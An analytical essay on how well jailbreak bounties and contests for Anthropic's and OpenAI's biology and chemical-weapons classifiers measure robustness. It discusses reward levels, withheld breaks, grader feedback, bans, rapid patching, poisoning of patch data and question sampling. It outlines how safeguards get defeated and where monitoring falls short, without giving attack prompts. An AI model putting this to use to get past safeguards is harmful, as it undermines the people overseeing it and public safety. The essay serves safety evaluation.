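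Anthropic does not report how many experts there were, how long they worked, or whether they faced the same questions and grading as the entrants. It is therefore unclear how much skill, time and the tools each contributed to their success. The difference matters because a novice can't easily acquire years of experience but may be able to copy or buy a tool. Anthropic says some participants in the prototype bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks, so automation is not confined to experts.

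The footnote concerns the two-stage system, not the later production-grade one. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak of the production-grade system, but it doesn't say that the same experts tried. Until someone reports such an attempt, the system's resistance in that bounty should count as a result about bounty entrants only. The result is still relevant to a safety case built around novices, who would presumably find it harder than the experts did to put in the right kind of "substantial effort".

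### What an hour of attack pays

Low pay is one reason experts might stay away. In the prototype bounty, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, or about $20 an hour. Because the hours are uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from $13 to $29. The total includes nearly $3,000 paid for survey answers, but leaving it out hardly changes the average.

The demo paid less. Anthropic offered two prizes totaling $30,000, or about $8 an hour over the 3,700 hours in the narrower count. It later decided to reward the other two successful participants as well, which raised the average to about $15 an hour. The lower figure better measures the incentive, since nobody could have been working for money that Anthropic had not yet offered.

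On average, both contests paid entrants far less than the $125 an hour at which Schneier valued a competent analyst's time in 1998. But a strong entrant could hope to earn more than the average. A specialist deciding whether to enter would weigh their expected winnings against the value of the hours required.

The rewards have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in the prototype bounty. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000, which is also the figure in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the terms of its ongoing invited programme. OpenAI started higher, at $25,000, in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). It kept that figure for GPT-5.5 and doubled it to $50,000 in July 2026.

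The last column of the table below gives the chance of success a specialist would need to break even. It assumes that an hour of the specialist's time is worth $125 and that finding the jailbreak takes 100 hours, as it did for the only such jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier.

| Programme | Top reward | Who could earn it | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: prototype bounty, 2024 | $15,000 | Each qualifying report | 83% |
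| Anthropic: demo, February 2025 | $20,000 | First finder only | 63% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | $25,000 | Finders of verified universal jailbreaks | 50% |
| Anthropic: ongoing programme, terms of March 2026 | $35,000 | Each finder of a novel universal jailbreak | 36% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | First finder only | 50% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | First finder only | 50% |
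| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | Not stated | 25% |

These percentages are only a rough guide. Schneier's rate is almost thirty years old, and a specialist in 2026 may well charge more, which would raise the chance of success needed to break even. Where only the first finder wins, the specialist must also beat everyone else. Several programmes, though, pay something for partial success, which lowers the risk of earning nothing.

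The work may have grown faster than the reward. Anthropic's entrants needed an average of 27 hours to find a jailbreak that answered every question on the two-classifier system, and 100 hours on the exchange classifier, although the second figure comes from one case. Anthropic's top reward rose by 40%, from $25,000 in the bounty of May 2025 to $35,000 in the current programme. A specialist might reasonably lose interest if the larger reward takes 100 hours or more to earn.

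### What to compare a prize with

The prizes for a universal jailbreak, such as $35,000 or $50,000, are all tiny compared with the billions of dollars of damage that an attack with a biological weapon could do. Some of them are rather generous, though, compared with what the modelled attacker could spend.

To judge whether a contest tests a safeguard against novices, the reward should be compared with the novice's budget, because an attacker can't pay for a jailbreak with the damage it will later cause. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000, which would also have to cover materials and equipment. Anthropic's earlier rewards were below this budget. Its current $35,000 reward and OpenAI's $50,000 reward are above it, so someone who finds a jailbreak and wants money would earn more by reporting it than by selling it to one such novice.

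The argument holds only if there is one buyer. Several people can use the same jailbreak, so its finder can sell it more than once. Six novices who each paid $10,000, a third of each one's budget, would together pay more than OpenAI's reward. A developer who wants to outbid the market has to consider what all the likely buyers would pay in total.

The comparison does not carry over to richer attackers either. Five specialists working full time for three months put in about 2,600 hours, which would cost $325,000 at $125 an hour. OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 is less than a sixth of that. If no entrant breaks the system for that reward, the result is weak evidence about what such a team could do, even if every entrant was competent and tried hard.

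How much a developer should spend on finding jailbreaks before attackers do depends partly on the damage they could cause. If an undiscovered jailbreak raised the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand, removing it would be worth $1 million. A $35,000 reward can therefore be large enough to test a defence against novices but still be much less than the developer ought to pay to learn of such a jailbreak. This may be why some people call the prizes generous and others call them derisory.

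### Withheld and unfinished breaks

A contest's result includes only the jailbreaks that entrants submit, and an entrant who expects a bigger prize later has a reason to hold one back. If the reward is going to double, waiting has the higher expected payout when there is a better than even chance that the jailbreak will still work and that nobody else will have reported it. OpenAI doubled its reward while GPT-5.5 was still in scope, so an entrant who found a universal jailbreak in May and kept it until July could have claimed $50,000 instead of $25,000. There is no sign that anyone did this, but a developer that repeatedly raises its rewards teaches entrants that waiting may earn them more.

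Reputation can also be a reason to withhold a jailbreak, because security researchers normally build theirs by publishing findings. Participants in Anthropic's ongoing programme may disclose that they take part, but they need the company's agreement to disclose the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has resolved them. OpenAI's confidentiality terms are similarly strict. Such terms have good safety reasons, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons would help people who want to build them. But a researcher who would rather publish than be paid, or who wants to reuse the technique elsewhere, has reason not to enter or not to submit.

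Some rules discourage finders from withholding a jailbreak. If only the first finder wins, or if a jailbreak must be novel, each day of delay risks losing the prize. This risk matters less to a finder who doesn't expect competition. If one person in 500 can find a jailbreak, a pool of 183 people that contains any such person contains exactly one about 83% of the time. Finders can't know that they are alone, but a very difficult contest gives them some reason to suspect it.

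When finders withhold breaks, the upper limit on the discovery rate also rises. If only half of finders report them, the prototype bounty's limit of one break per 1,570 hours becomes one per 785 hours. Nobody knows what proportion report, so a developer who cites hours without a break is implicitly assuming that nearly all finders do.

Entrants may also report a jailbreak before they have made it as good as they could. The prototype bounty paid for any answer that earned at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answer, and Anthropic did not tell participants their exact scores. An entrant with a qualifying answer therefore had no financial reason to extract more detail and could not tell from the feedback how much was missing. Anthropic acknowledges that its red-teamers might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives.

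This affects the stricter results most. The best report answers only five of ten questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Some of that shortfall may be due to the classifiers, and some to entrants who stopped once they met the standard for payment. Inflated rubric scores were an error in the other direction, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but the published figures don't show by how much.

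In the bounties on its two-stage and production-grade systems, Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail. This was a small improvement. On an award of $20,000, one more such answer was worth $1,000, or eight hours' pay at Schneier's rate. If going from half to three-quarters of the detail takes longer than that, a specialist working for money would still stop at half. Anthropic again paid nothing extra for detail beyond 75%.

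### Criticism of the payouts

An offer also has to be credible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written before OpenAI doubled its biology reward, criticises how little AI developers' programmes seem to pay out. OpenAI's general safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and its listed average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects.

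That bounty excludes jailbreaks, so the $250 figure doesn't show what OpenAI would pay for a universal jailbreak in biology, but it does bear on whether researchers trust the offer. The developers also keep considerable discretion. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information, and OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. A specialist who doubts that a borderline result will earn anything will value the offer at less than the advertised reward. Anthropic's decision to pay two demo participants more than it had promised should have helped its reputation on this point.

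The author's remedies mostly concern information and access. The author wants developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid, as far as they safely can. Developers should also make private programmes easier to enter, perhaps by letting unknown applicants show their skill in a test environment. A language model could grade the attempts to save staff time. The author also wants higher maximum rewards for the most serious findings, such as a way of helping someone with no expertise through every step of making a weapon. Wider access would bring in capable people without credentials, but it would do little to attract experts who already qualify and find the pay too low.

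### Curiosity and status

Perhaps pay per hour is the wrong measure, because many people attack models for fun. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says the company's researchers are driven by curiosity, creativity and the pursuit of flaws that others might miss. HackerOne ran the challenge and sells access to these researchers, so his description is partly advertising. But the forum post, which comes from outside the industry, also says that many people already look for such vulnerabilities and share them on Twitter for entertainment.

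The hours participants worked give this reply some support. Active participants in the prototype bounty averaged 26 hours over two months, or about three hours a week. The 339 people in the demo's narrower count averaged 11 hours in a single week, for less than half the hourly pay. The two counts used different rules, and a one-week deadline concentrates effort, but people clearly did not work in proportion to the money. Anthropic also published the names of the demo's winners, which may have mattered more to some of them than the prize.

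Curiosity is less likely to motivate people to do tedious work. A universal jailbreak requires finding a new way past a classifier, which is interesting, and then adapting it until the model has answered eight questions in full detail, which is mostly repetition. The demo can't show how many people would have done the repetitive part without a prize, because all four full passes came after the prizes were announced.

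Status also depends on an audience. The winner of an open challenge can expect attention and perhaps job offers. Participants in a private bounty can say they belong to the programme but can't show what they achieved. Developers have moved much of their testing in dangerous fields to private programmes, which removes much of the unpaid motivation and makes pay more important. The enthusiasm of the demo's participants is therefore not evidence that low pay doesn't matter in a confidential bounty.

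### Raising the prize or paying the market price

A developer can remove doubts about the prize by raising it until someone wins. The result is then a price, which is easier to interpret than a total of hours. If nobody claims the prize at $30,000 or later at $60,000, the developer has some evidence that a novice could not simply buy a jailbreak. If someone claims it at $60,000, the developer learns roughly how much money it takes to bring one forward and can repair the weakness.

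If entrants know that a prize will rise, however, they have a reason to wait. Someone who alone has found a jailbreak does best by waiting until just before someone else is likely to claim the prize, so the final price may be much higher than the finder would have accepted at the start. The developer would then overestimate the robustness of its system. It could avoid announcing increases in advance, but entrants would soon notice the pattern. A very high prize would also attract more people to the search, and some of them might sell their findings to other buyers.

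Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also watch the black market for jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks and buys others on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. During deployment, its red team has a budget comparable to the novice's and may spend it on the dark web. The developer adds what it finds to the training data of the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

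Buying jailbreaks on the black market would reach people who never enter contests, including some who withhold jailbreaks in order to sell them. It also ties the price to what the threat actor can afford, which a fixed prize does only by luck. But it finances the sellers and encourages them to find more. A seller can keep a copy or sell to others first, so the purchase is worth most if the developer fixes the weakness quickly. The market may also be too small to have a meaningful price, particularly for jailbreaks that help with weapons, where buyers are few and have strong reasons to hide. If none are offered for sale, it could be that nobody has one, or only that the owner doesn't advertise.

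Developers can also pay for effort directly. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, hired specialists receive a flat wage, plus a bonus that grows with the amount of risk they demonstrate. The developer drops those who perform much worse than the others and ensures that none holds shares in the company or would gain from a release. A wage attracts people who can't afford to work 100 hours for nothing, and the developer knows who they are and what they tried. At $125 an hour, the prototype bounty's 4,720 hours would have cost $590,000, about six times what Anthropic paid. That is still less than the $1 million at which the earlier example valued removing a single dangerous jailbreak.

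## What do a short window and a fixed defence leave out?

Even a well-paid specialist needs time to find a jailbreak, and Anthropic's February demo gave entrants one week. The classifiers stayed the same throughout. Attackers can work on a live product for months, so a short window makes a system look more robust than it will be in use. But the developer of a live product can also respond to attacks, so testing a fixed defence has the opposite effect.

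### Seven days in February

Anthropic published the demo's dates along with its results. The Decoder (2025) includes a post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, from the day before the demo closed.

| Date in 2025 | State of the demo | Result if it had closed then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Opens, with no prize on offer | |
| 5 February | Anthropic offers $10,000 and $20,000 | Held |
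| 8 February, after five days | Nobody has passed all eight questions | Held |
| 9 February | Leike announces a first full pass, but no universal jailbreak yet | Fell for a full pass, held for a universal one |
| 10 February | Closes after four full passes, one by a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal | Fell |

If Anthropic had planned a five-day contest, it would have reported that nobody got through. The classifiers would have had exactly the same weakness.

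Leike's post says the first full pass came after about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, but Anthropic published the same totals for the whole week. Either the remaining time added too little to change the rounded figures, or Anthropic didn't update them. If it didn't update them, the demo's average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours slightly overstates how often participants found one.

The hours required help explain why the successes came late. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's case for the safeguards on its more dangerous models, each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Someone who worked eight hours a day from the opening would have reached 33 hours on the fifth day and 50 on the seventh. Someone with a job who worked three hours an evening would have finished the week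 with 21. An entrant who joined for the prize money had five days left and would have needed almost seven hours a day to reach 33.

Passing therefore took about as much time as the week allowed, and only people who could free up their schedules had a realistic chance. The four who passed spent about 200 of the 3,700 hours. The other 335 people in the narrower count averaged about ten hours each, less than a third of the time the fastest successful participant needed. Two of those 335 had answered seven questions when the demo closed. Everyone who passed the last question spent at least three hours of active work on it, so a few more days might well have produced more passes.

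Running a challenge for longer does not solve this by itself. The prototype bounty ran for two months, but its active participants averaged only about 16 hours each by Anthropic's cautious estimate of 3,000 hours in total, or 26 by its central estimate of 4,720. That system was different and stricter, and may have taken more than 50 hours to break. For a fair test, an organiser has to pay or persuade entrants to keep trying for several times as long as a success is likely to take.

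### What the next user pays

Attackers also improve while a product is on sale, and a contest that ends after a week doesn't record the resulting decline in its defences. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks have evolved to exploit previously unknown weaknesses, and that further testing exposed two broad kinds of attack to which the original classifiers were still vulnerable. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a jailbreak detector trained on one month of labelled data became less accurate over the next nine months as successful jailbreaks changed. Its error rates stayed fairly low, but a product that handles millions of harmless conversations needs them to be extremely low.

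Sharing makes a bigger difference. A challenge measures the effort of first discovering a jailbreak, but most attackers on a live product would only have to apply one that somebody else had found. If one person spends 50 hours finding a jailbreak and posts it, and 99 others use it without further work, the average time is half an hour each. The discovery need not take long either, since a thousand hobbyists who each tried for an hour a week would get through the demo's 3,700 hours in less than four weeks, and only one of them would have to publish a working jailbreak.

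The Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the draft scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, from zero to three. A jailbreak scores zero for discovery if finding it takes a lot of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its discovery score from zero to three without any change to the guarded model. If a defence holds during a challenge, that is evidence about the discovery score before publication.

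Using a jailbreak that someone else has found can still take considerable effort, however. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that turns any forbidden question into one the model will answer in full, and that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. By that definition, the second user needs almost no effort. But the successful strategy in the demo seems not to have met it, since even someone who already had seven answers needed three hours or more to get the eighth. Anthropic expects a would-be weapon-maker to need dozens of queries. At three hours each, 24 queries would take 72 hours, more than the average successful participant spent on the whole contest.

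That estimate is probably too high. The last question may have been unusually hard, and once a jailbreak is public, other people can refine it until using it takes no skill. Users may instead get worse answers. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it much less, and the company finds that variation worrying because attackers may learn to keep more of the model's ability. Even so, the effort recorded in a contest overstates the effort needed by everyone after the first finder, and they are nearly all of the attackers when a product is widely attacked.

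### Instant feedback

Anthropic lists two conditions that made the demo easier than real misuse. One was that its automatic grader judged answers instantly. A real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions, which is slow, expensive and dangerous.

The grader's feedback seems to have helped entrants a great deal. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of it. If each round had required a day in a laboratory, that question alone would have taken well over a month. The prototype bounty gave entrants only one round of feedback for most of its run, so the feedback, rather than the classifiers, could explain some of the difference between the two results.

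Anthropic's comparison with the laboratory slightly exaggerates the advantage of having the demo's grader. A trained chemist can often tell a good answer by reading it, and even a novice can compare several answers or show them to another chatbot. These checks are less reliable than a grader supplied with the expected details, but they take only minutes. The grader therefore makes the system look weaker than it would be against a novice, though nobody has measured by how much. It makes much less difference when the comparison is with experts.

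A developer could test without this help. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle feedback:

1. Red-teamers don't know what the right answer contains, and lose heavily for each wrong submission.
2. They don't know the answer but can submit without penalty, perhaps once every five minutes.
3. They know the answer in advance and only have to get the model to produce it.

Penalties for wrong answers put the red team closest to the position of a real attacker, who loses time with each one. But they work only while the red team doesn't know the subject, and in continuous testing the same people eventually see the same questions again. Clymer and colleagues allow submissions without penalties in their main proposal, because it is safer to overestimate the attacker. On that view, the demo's grader was a reasonable choice, and its effect should be reported with the result rather than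 removed.

### Bans, monitoring and patches

The other condition on Anthropic's list is that the classifiers stayed the same throughout, so entrants could look for weaknesses in one fixed set. Anthropic says that in a real deployment it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. Clymer and colleagues add account bans, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't mention.

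Bans limit how many attempts a user can make. In a November 2026 report, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of being broken on chemical weapons in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a 76% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The demo's 339 entrants averaged almost 900 chats each, and a developer would be very unlikely to let a paying customer send that many about nerve agents.

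In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, the developer temporarily suspends a user who makes repeated suspicious requests, then warns them, and then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the police. How much the bans delay an attacker depends on how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a jailbreak takes 300 flagged messages and the developer bans an account at the tenth, so the attacker uses 30 accounts. If each needs only an email address and five minutes, the bans add two and a half hours. If each needs a verified identity that takes five hours to obtain, they add 150 hours, three times what the demo's successful participants spent on average.

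Attackers can also practise on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks developed on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. Those attacks targeted agents rather than weapons classifiers, so the finding may not carry over fully. To the extent that it does, an attacker can make most of their mistakes on an unmonitored system and use only the finished method on the guarded one.

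Anthropic monitors past conversations with larger classifiers, which can be more accurate than the live ones because no user is waiting for the result. They can't undo an answer already given, but they can help the company find the account and the jailbreak, and so block further answers. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs weeks of help, but it does little to stop one who needs a single fact.

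Once a developer patches a jailbreak, it stops working for everyone who has it. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) describes a method in which a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the developer uses them to train or adjust the defence. Given a single example of each attack strategy, two versions of the method cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than fifteen. One of the two, which matches text patterns, was noticeably worse against variants of the strategies, so a defence that blocks an attack as reported can still be weak against variants of it.

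Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype bounty, which it divided by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. If every try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 190 tries per success instead of nine. With a ban at the tenth flag, the attacker could need nineteen accounts instead of one, so patches and bans strengthen each other. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but releasing it could take days.

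One weakness of the test is that people wrote the later prompts against the unpatched system and had no chance to respond to the patch. A live attacker who finds a method blocked will change it, and Anthropic expects some methods to need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months. Patching also raised the share of questions the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Attackers can also target the patching process. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can corrupt the training data of a rapid-response system, which can make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks.

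### Credit for untested layers

Anthropic is surely right that bans, monitoring and patches make a live product harder to misuse, but the demo does not show how much harder. A developer could cite these layers to excuse almost any defeat in a public challenge, and as long as nobody has attacked the layers themselves, there would be no evidence against the excuse.

In May 2025, the company told readers to expect a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on one day in five to ten, or less often. That share is the average life of a public jailbreak divided by the average time between new ones. If each lasts five days before the company fixes it, one every 25 to 50 days would produce that share. If each lasts one day, one every five to ten days would. A contest with fixed classifiers offers some evidence about how often jailbreaks appear, but none about how long they last.

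The value of a quick patch also depends on what the attacker does before it arrives. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because practical work takes up the rest of the day. A patch within 24 hours would then leave the novice with three answers, whereas a contestant can put all eight questions to the model in an afternoon. But a novice with a working jailbreak could do the same and save the answers for later. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. It thinks sustained advice is far more useful than one short session, but says it isn't confident how likely the alternative is. If a short session is enough, monitoring and patching protect much less, and the demo's fixed defence was a reasonable model of the product.

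Clymer and colleagues propose testing each layer of defence separately, which is a fair way to credit account bans. In their main evaluation, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells them when a ban would have happened and adds the time they would have lost. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

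They treat patching in a similar way. Because red-teamers may find only a handful of jailbreaks, the developer makes several variations of each, gives them to different members of the team, and observes how long each remains useful. This is a better test than replaying old prompts, because people can adapt to the patch. Contest organisers could use both ideas with little extra work. For instance, Anthropic could have reported how many of its successful participants would have lost their accounts before the eighth question.

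Some testing of this kind has begun. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the systems in its bounty to learn whether they detect people who get past the defences, and the terms of its ongoing programme include the same aim. OpenAI required entrants in its GPT-5.5 bounty to avoid setting off moderation, so a jailbreak that triggered it would not have won. Neither company's announcements give a detection rate. Until one does, outsiders can reasonably assume that the layers help, but should not put a number on how much. Monitors that resemble the live classifiers may also tend to miss the same attacks.

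Withdrawing a model is one response that is certain to stop every attacker. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch in 2026. Anthropic has since made the model available again worldwide. Because withdrawal also cuts off every customer, its value as a safeguard depends on whether someone is willing to use it.

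### Attackers who arrive with practice

The Gray Swan agent contest ran for a month and added new tasks each week, so its entrants had longer to learn. The result for OpenAI's o3 model suggests that they did. The organisers added o3 late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. The paper doesn't explain why. Most likely, entrants had spent weeks practising on other models and came to o3 with methods that already worked, though they may also have concentrated on the new model or attacked it on an easier mix of tasks.

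Entering a contest late puts a model at a disadvantage in the ranking, but its results better predict how a product will hold up, because every new product faces people who have spent years attacking its predecessors and competitors. The same paper shows that attacks developed against some models also work on others. Its benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the contest broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had taken part, and most models in the test violated nearly all the policies within 10 to 100 attempts per policy.

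The February demo had the opposite problem, because few people had attacked a chatbot behind classifiers of this kind. Anthropic cautioned in May 2025 that attackers would probably adapt as such systems became common, and that defenders would too. After the demo, it also published the general types of strategy that had worked best. In a second contest, attackers would presumably have broken the same classifiers sooner. The first contest on any new type of defence therefore overstates its robustness, because the result partly reflects attackers' unfamiliarity with it.

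### Bounties without an end date

A standing bounty has no deadline, so someone who needs 100 hours can spread them over a year, and participants can use new techniques as soon as somebody invents them. Anthropic accepts reports at any time in its ongoing programme and gives participants free access to the model and classifiers live on its most advanced product. OpenAI has made its biology bounty open-ended too. A standing bounty can also cover jailbreaks that are already circulating. In May 2025 Anthropic began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks for biology that people had found on social media and forums. A contest limited to entrants' own discoveries would miss these.

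The defence changes too, which makes the test more realistic but the result harder to interpret. Suppose attackers spend 5,000 hours on a bounty over a year without breaking the defence, while the developer updates the classifiers every month. Each version has faced about 417 hours of attack, which by the rule of three is consistent with up to one break every 140 hours. All 5,000 hours count towards the latest version only if every version is at least as strong as the last, and a patch that closes one gap can open another. If a break does occur in the ninth month, it could reflect a new technique, a bad update or persistence, and a later contest on a different model can't show which. Standing programmes probably don't test the effect of bans either, since a developer has no reason to expel a tester it has invited.

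Replaying old attacks makes it somewhat easier to compare systems. Anthropic ran successful attacks from its early bounty against two systems. The one that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts blocked 93.1% of them, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. That is a fourfold reduction in misses, but the replay has the same limit as the patching test, because attackers can't adapt recorded attacks to the new system. A developer could get a better comparison by keeping an old version open to the same participants as the live one, for the same reward. If participants began to break the old version more often, that would mean attackers had improved, while a drop in breaks of the live version over the same months would mean its updates had helped.

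## Can eight or ten questions stand for a field of misuse?

A contest counts a break only when an entrant gets answers to the questions on its list. Anthropic used ten questions in the prototype bounty and eight in the demo, and OpenAI has gone from ten to five. Someone trying to build a weapon might need to ask any of a much larger set of questions. A developer who cites a contest as evidence about a whole field of misuse assumes that the list is a fair sample of that set, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

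### How organisers choose and grade the questions

Anthropic calls the prototype's questions "non-infohazardous", which presumably means it could show them to 405 invited outsiders without teaching them anything dangerous. The precaution is sensible, but it keeps the most sensitive questions off the list. The demo's first question was mild enough that Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, put it to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in February 2025 and got a confident answer. Such a question can test whether a classifier blocks requests about chemical weapons, but not whether an attacker who got past the classifier would learn anything new.

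After the prototype bounty, Anthropic recommended choosing questions that malicious actors would really need answered. But the more an answer would help an attacker, the less an organiser will want hundreds of people working to extract it.

Short lists also save work for organizers and entrants. Anthropic builds each rubric from five sample answers by a model without safeguards, and entrants often have to adapt their approach to each question. In one of Anthropic's later bounties, jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find. At that pace, fifty questions would take about 170 hours, although a truly universal strategy should need little extra work for each new question.

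An entrant can meet the "half the detail" standard by covering about a third of the topics in a rubric. Anthropic merges the topics that recur in the five sample answers into one list. A typical unguarded answer covers about two-thirds of that list, and an entrant needs half of that average. In an example that Anthropic published, five topics out of twelve were enough.

### The hardest question

The questions in the prototype bounty varied widely in difficulty. Of the 113 reports, Anthropic set aside 28 as inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. Only four of the other 85 reached the half-detail mark on the hardest question, while more than thirty reached it on the easiest.

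Winning required all ten answers, so at most four of the 85 reports could have won, however well the rest did on the other nine questions. If Anthropic had used only the easiest question, the defence would have failed more than thirty times. So the result of a contest can depend on one or two questions the organiser happened to include.

These counts are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, so entrants had reason to start with those that looked easiest, and some may never have seriously tried the hardest. Even if differences in effort explain part of the gap, a sevenfold difference among ten questions suggests that another ten could have given a noticeably different result.

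### The chance of passing every question

If an organiser draws n questions at random from everything an attacker in the field might ask, a jailbreak strategy that works on a share p of the field will pass all n with probability pⁿ. A strategy that works on 80% of the field has a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of passing all of eight questions. An eight-question contest that requires a perfect score would therefore miss about five out of six such strategies, even though each would be very useful to an attacker.

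A perfect score is fairly strong evidence that a strategy works on most of the field. A strategy that works on a share p of the field passes all eight questions with probability p⁸. That probability is 5% when p is 0.69, so at 95% confidence, a strategy with a perfect score works on at least 69% of the field.

The table gives the same calculations for other lists and for the looser standard of six out of eight that Anthropic used to count high-risk vulnerabilities in its later bounties.

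| Requirement | Chance of passing if the strategy works on 50% of the field | On 80% | On 95% | Share of the field that a bare pass demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% | At least 55% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.4% | 17% | 66% | At least 69% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | At least 74% |
| 6 or more of 8 | 14% | 80% | 99% | At least 40% |

When OpenAI cut its list from ten questions to five, it tripled the chance that a strategy that works on 80% of the field would win, but it also made a win weaker evidence that a strategy works across the field. Any requirement on so short a list involves this trade-off. The six-of-eight rule passes most of the strategies that a perfect-score rule would miss, but it also passes one in seven of those that work on only half the field.

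### Why real lists are not random samples

The calculation assumes the strategy existed before anyone drew the questions. In the contests, entrants see the questions first and can keep adjusting a strategy until it passes. Someone whose strategy works on 80% of questions will work on the ones it fails, so a perfect-score rule misses fewer good strategies than the table implies.

However, a win then proves less. Suppose an entrant tries a hundred variants of a strategy, each of which works on a different random half of the field. The chance that at least one passes all eight questions is 32%, and its success would be almost no evidence about the rest of the field. Anthropic's judges faced a milder version of this problem in the demo, where one participant changed approach considerably from question to question.

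Every entrant also faces the same list, so one question that resists a whole family of strategies can stop all of them. A hundred failures are then little more evidence than one. If strategies failed on different questions, a contest with many good strategies would probably produce a winner.

An attacker needs help with particular parts of the field, not a random sample of it. Anthropic's published rules for its chemical-weapons classifier cover acquisition, production, formulation and delivery, along with ways round export controls and supplier checks. Eight questions allow only one or two on each of these topics. An attacker who already has a supplier doesn't need a jailbreak that works on acquisition, and one who is stuck on production gains nothing from a jailbreak that works on everything else. An organiser could at least say how many questions fall under each heading, which would reveal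 little to an attacker.

### Errors in grading

Graders can also give entrants too much credit or too little. The most successful entrants in the prototype bounty owed much of their success to loosely related or padded answers. In one example Anthropic reproduces, an entrant's answer to a question about a toxin matched eight of the rubric's twelve topics without mentioning the toxin, while an unguarded model's answer matched ten. Anthropic read both and found the entrant's answer less useful for making the toxin. The scores were close because the grader counted topics, many of which also come up in harmless laboratory work.

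For its later automated tests, Anthropic added a step in which a language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question. The company found that this reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

The opposite error occurred in the demo, where the grader was Claude and sometimes refused to grade. Anthropic reported that refusals were rare overall but reached 10% on the fourth question. Most entrants who got a refusal ran the grader again, and a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes, so the errors probably delayed entrants rather than denying them prizes. But if a grader refuses most often when an answer is most dangerous, it will tend to miss the successes that matter most. In a contest that allows only one retry, as most of the prototype bounty did, the same fault could make a broken defence appear to hold.

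An answer on the right subject may still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examines 154 answers in which models appeared to help but deliberately included errors. Five existing grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. The researchers then built a grader that splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, and checks whether the order makes sense, and it accepted 42%. On three of four public benchmarks, the new grader also rejected between 22% and 51% of a sample of answers that earlier graders had counted as successes.

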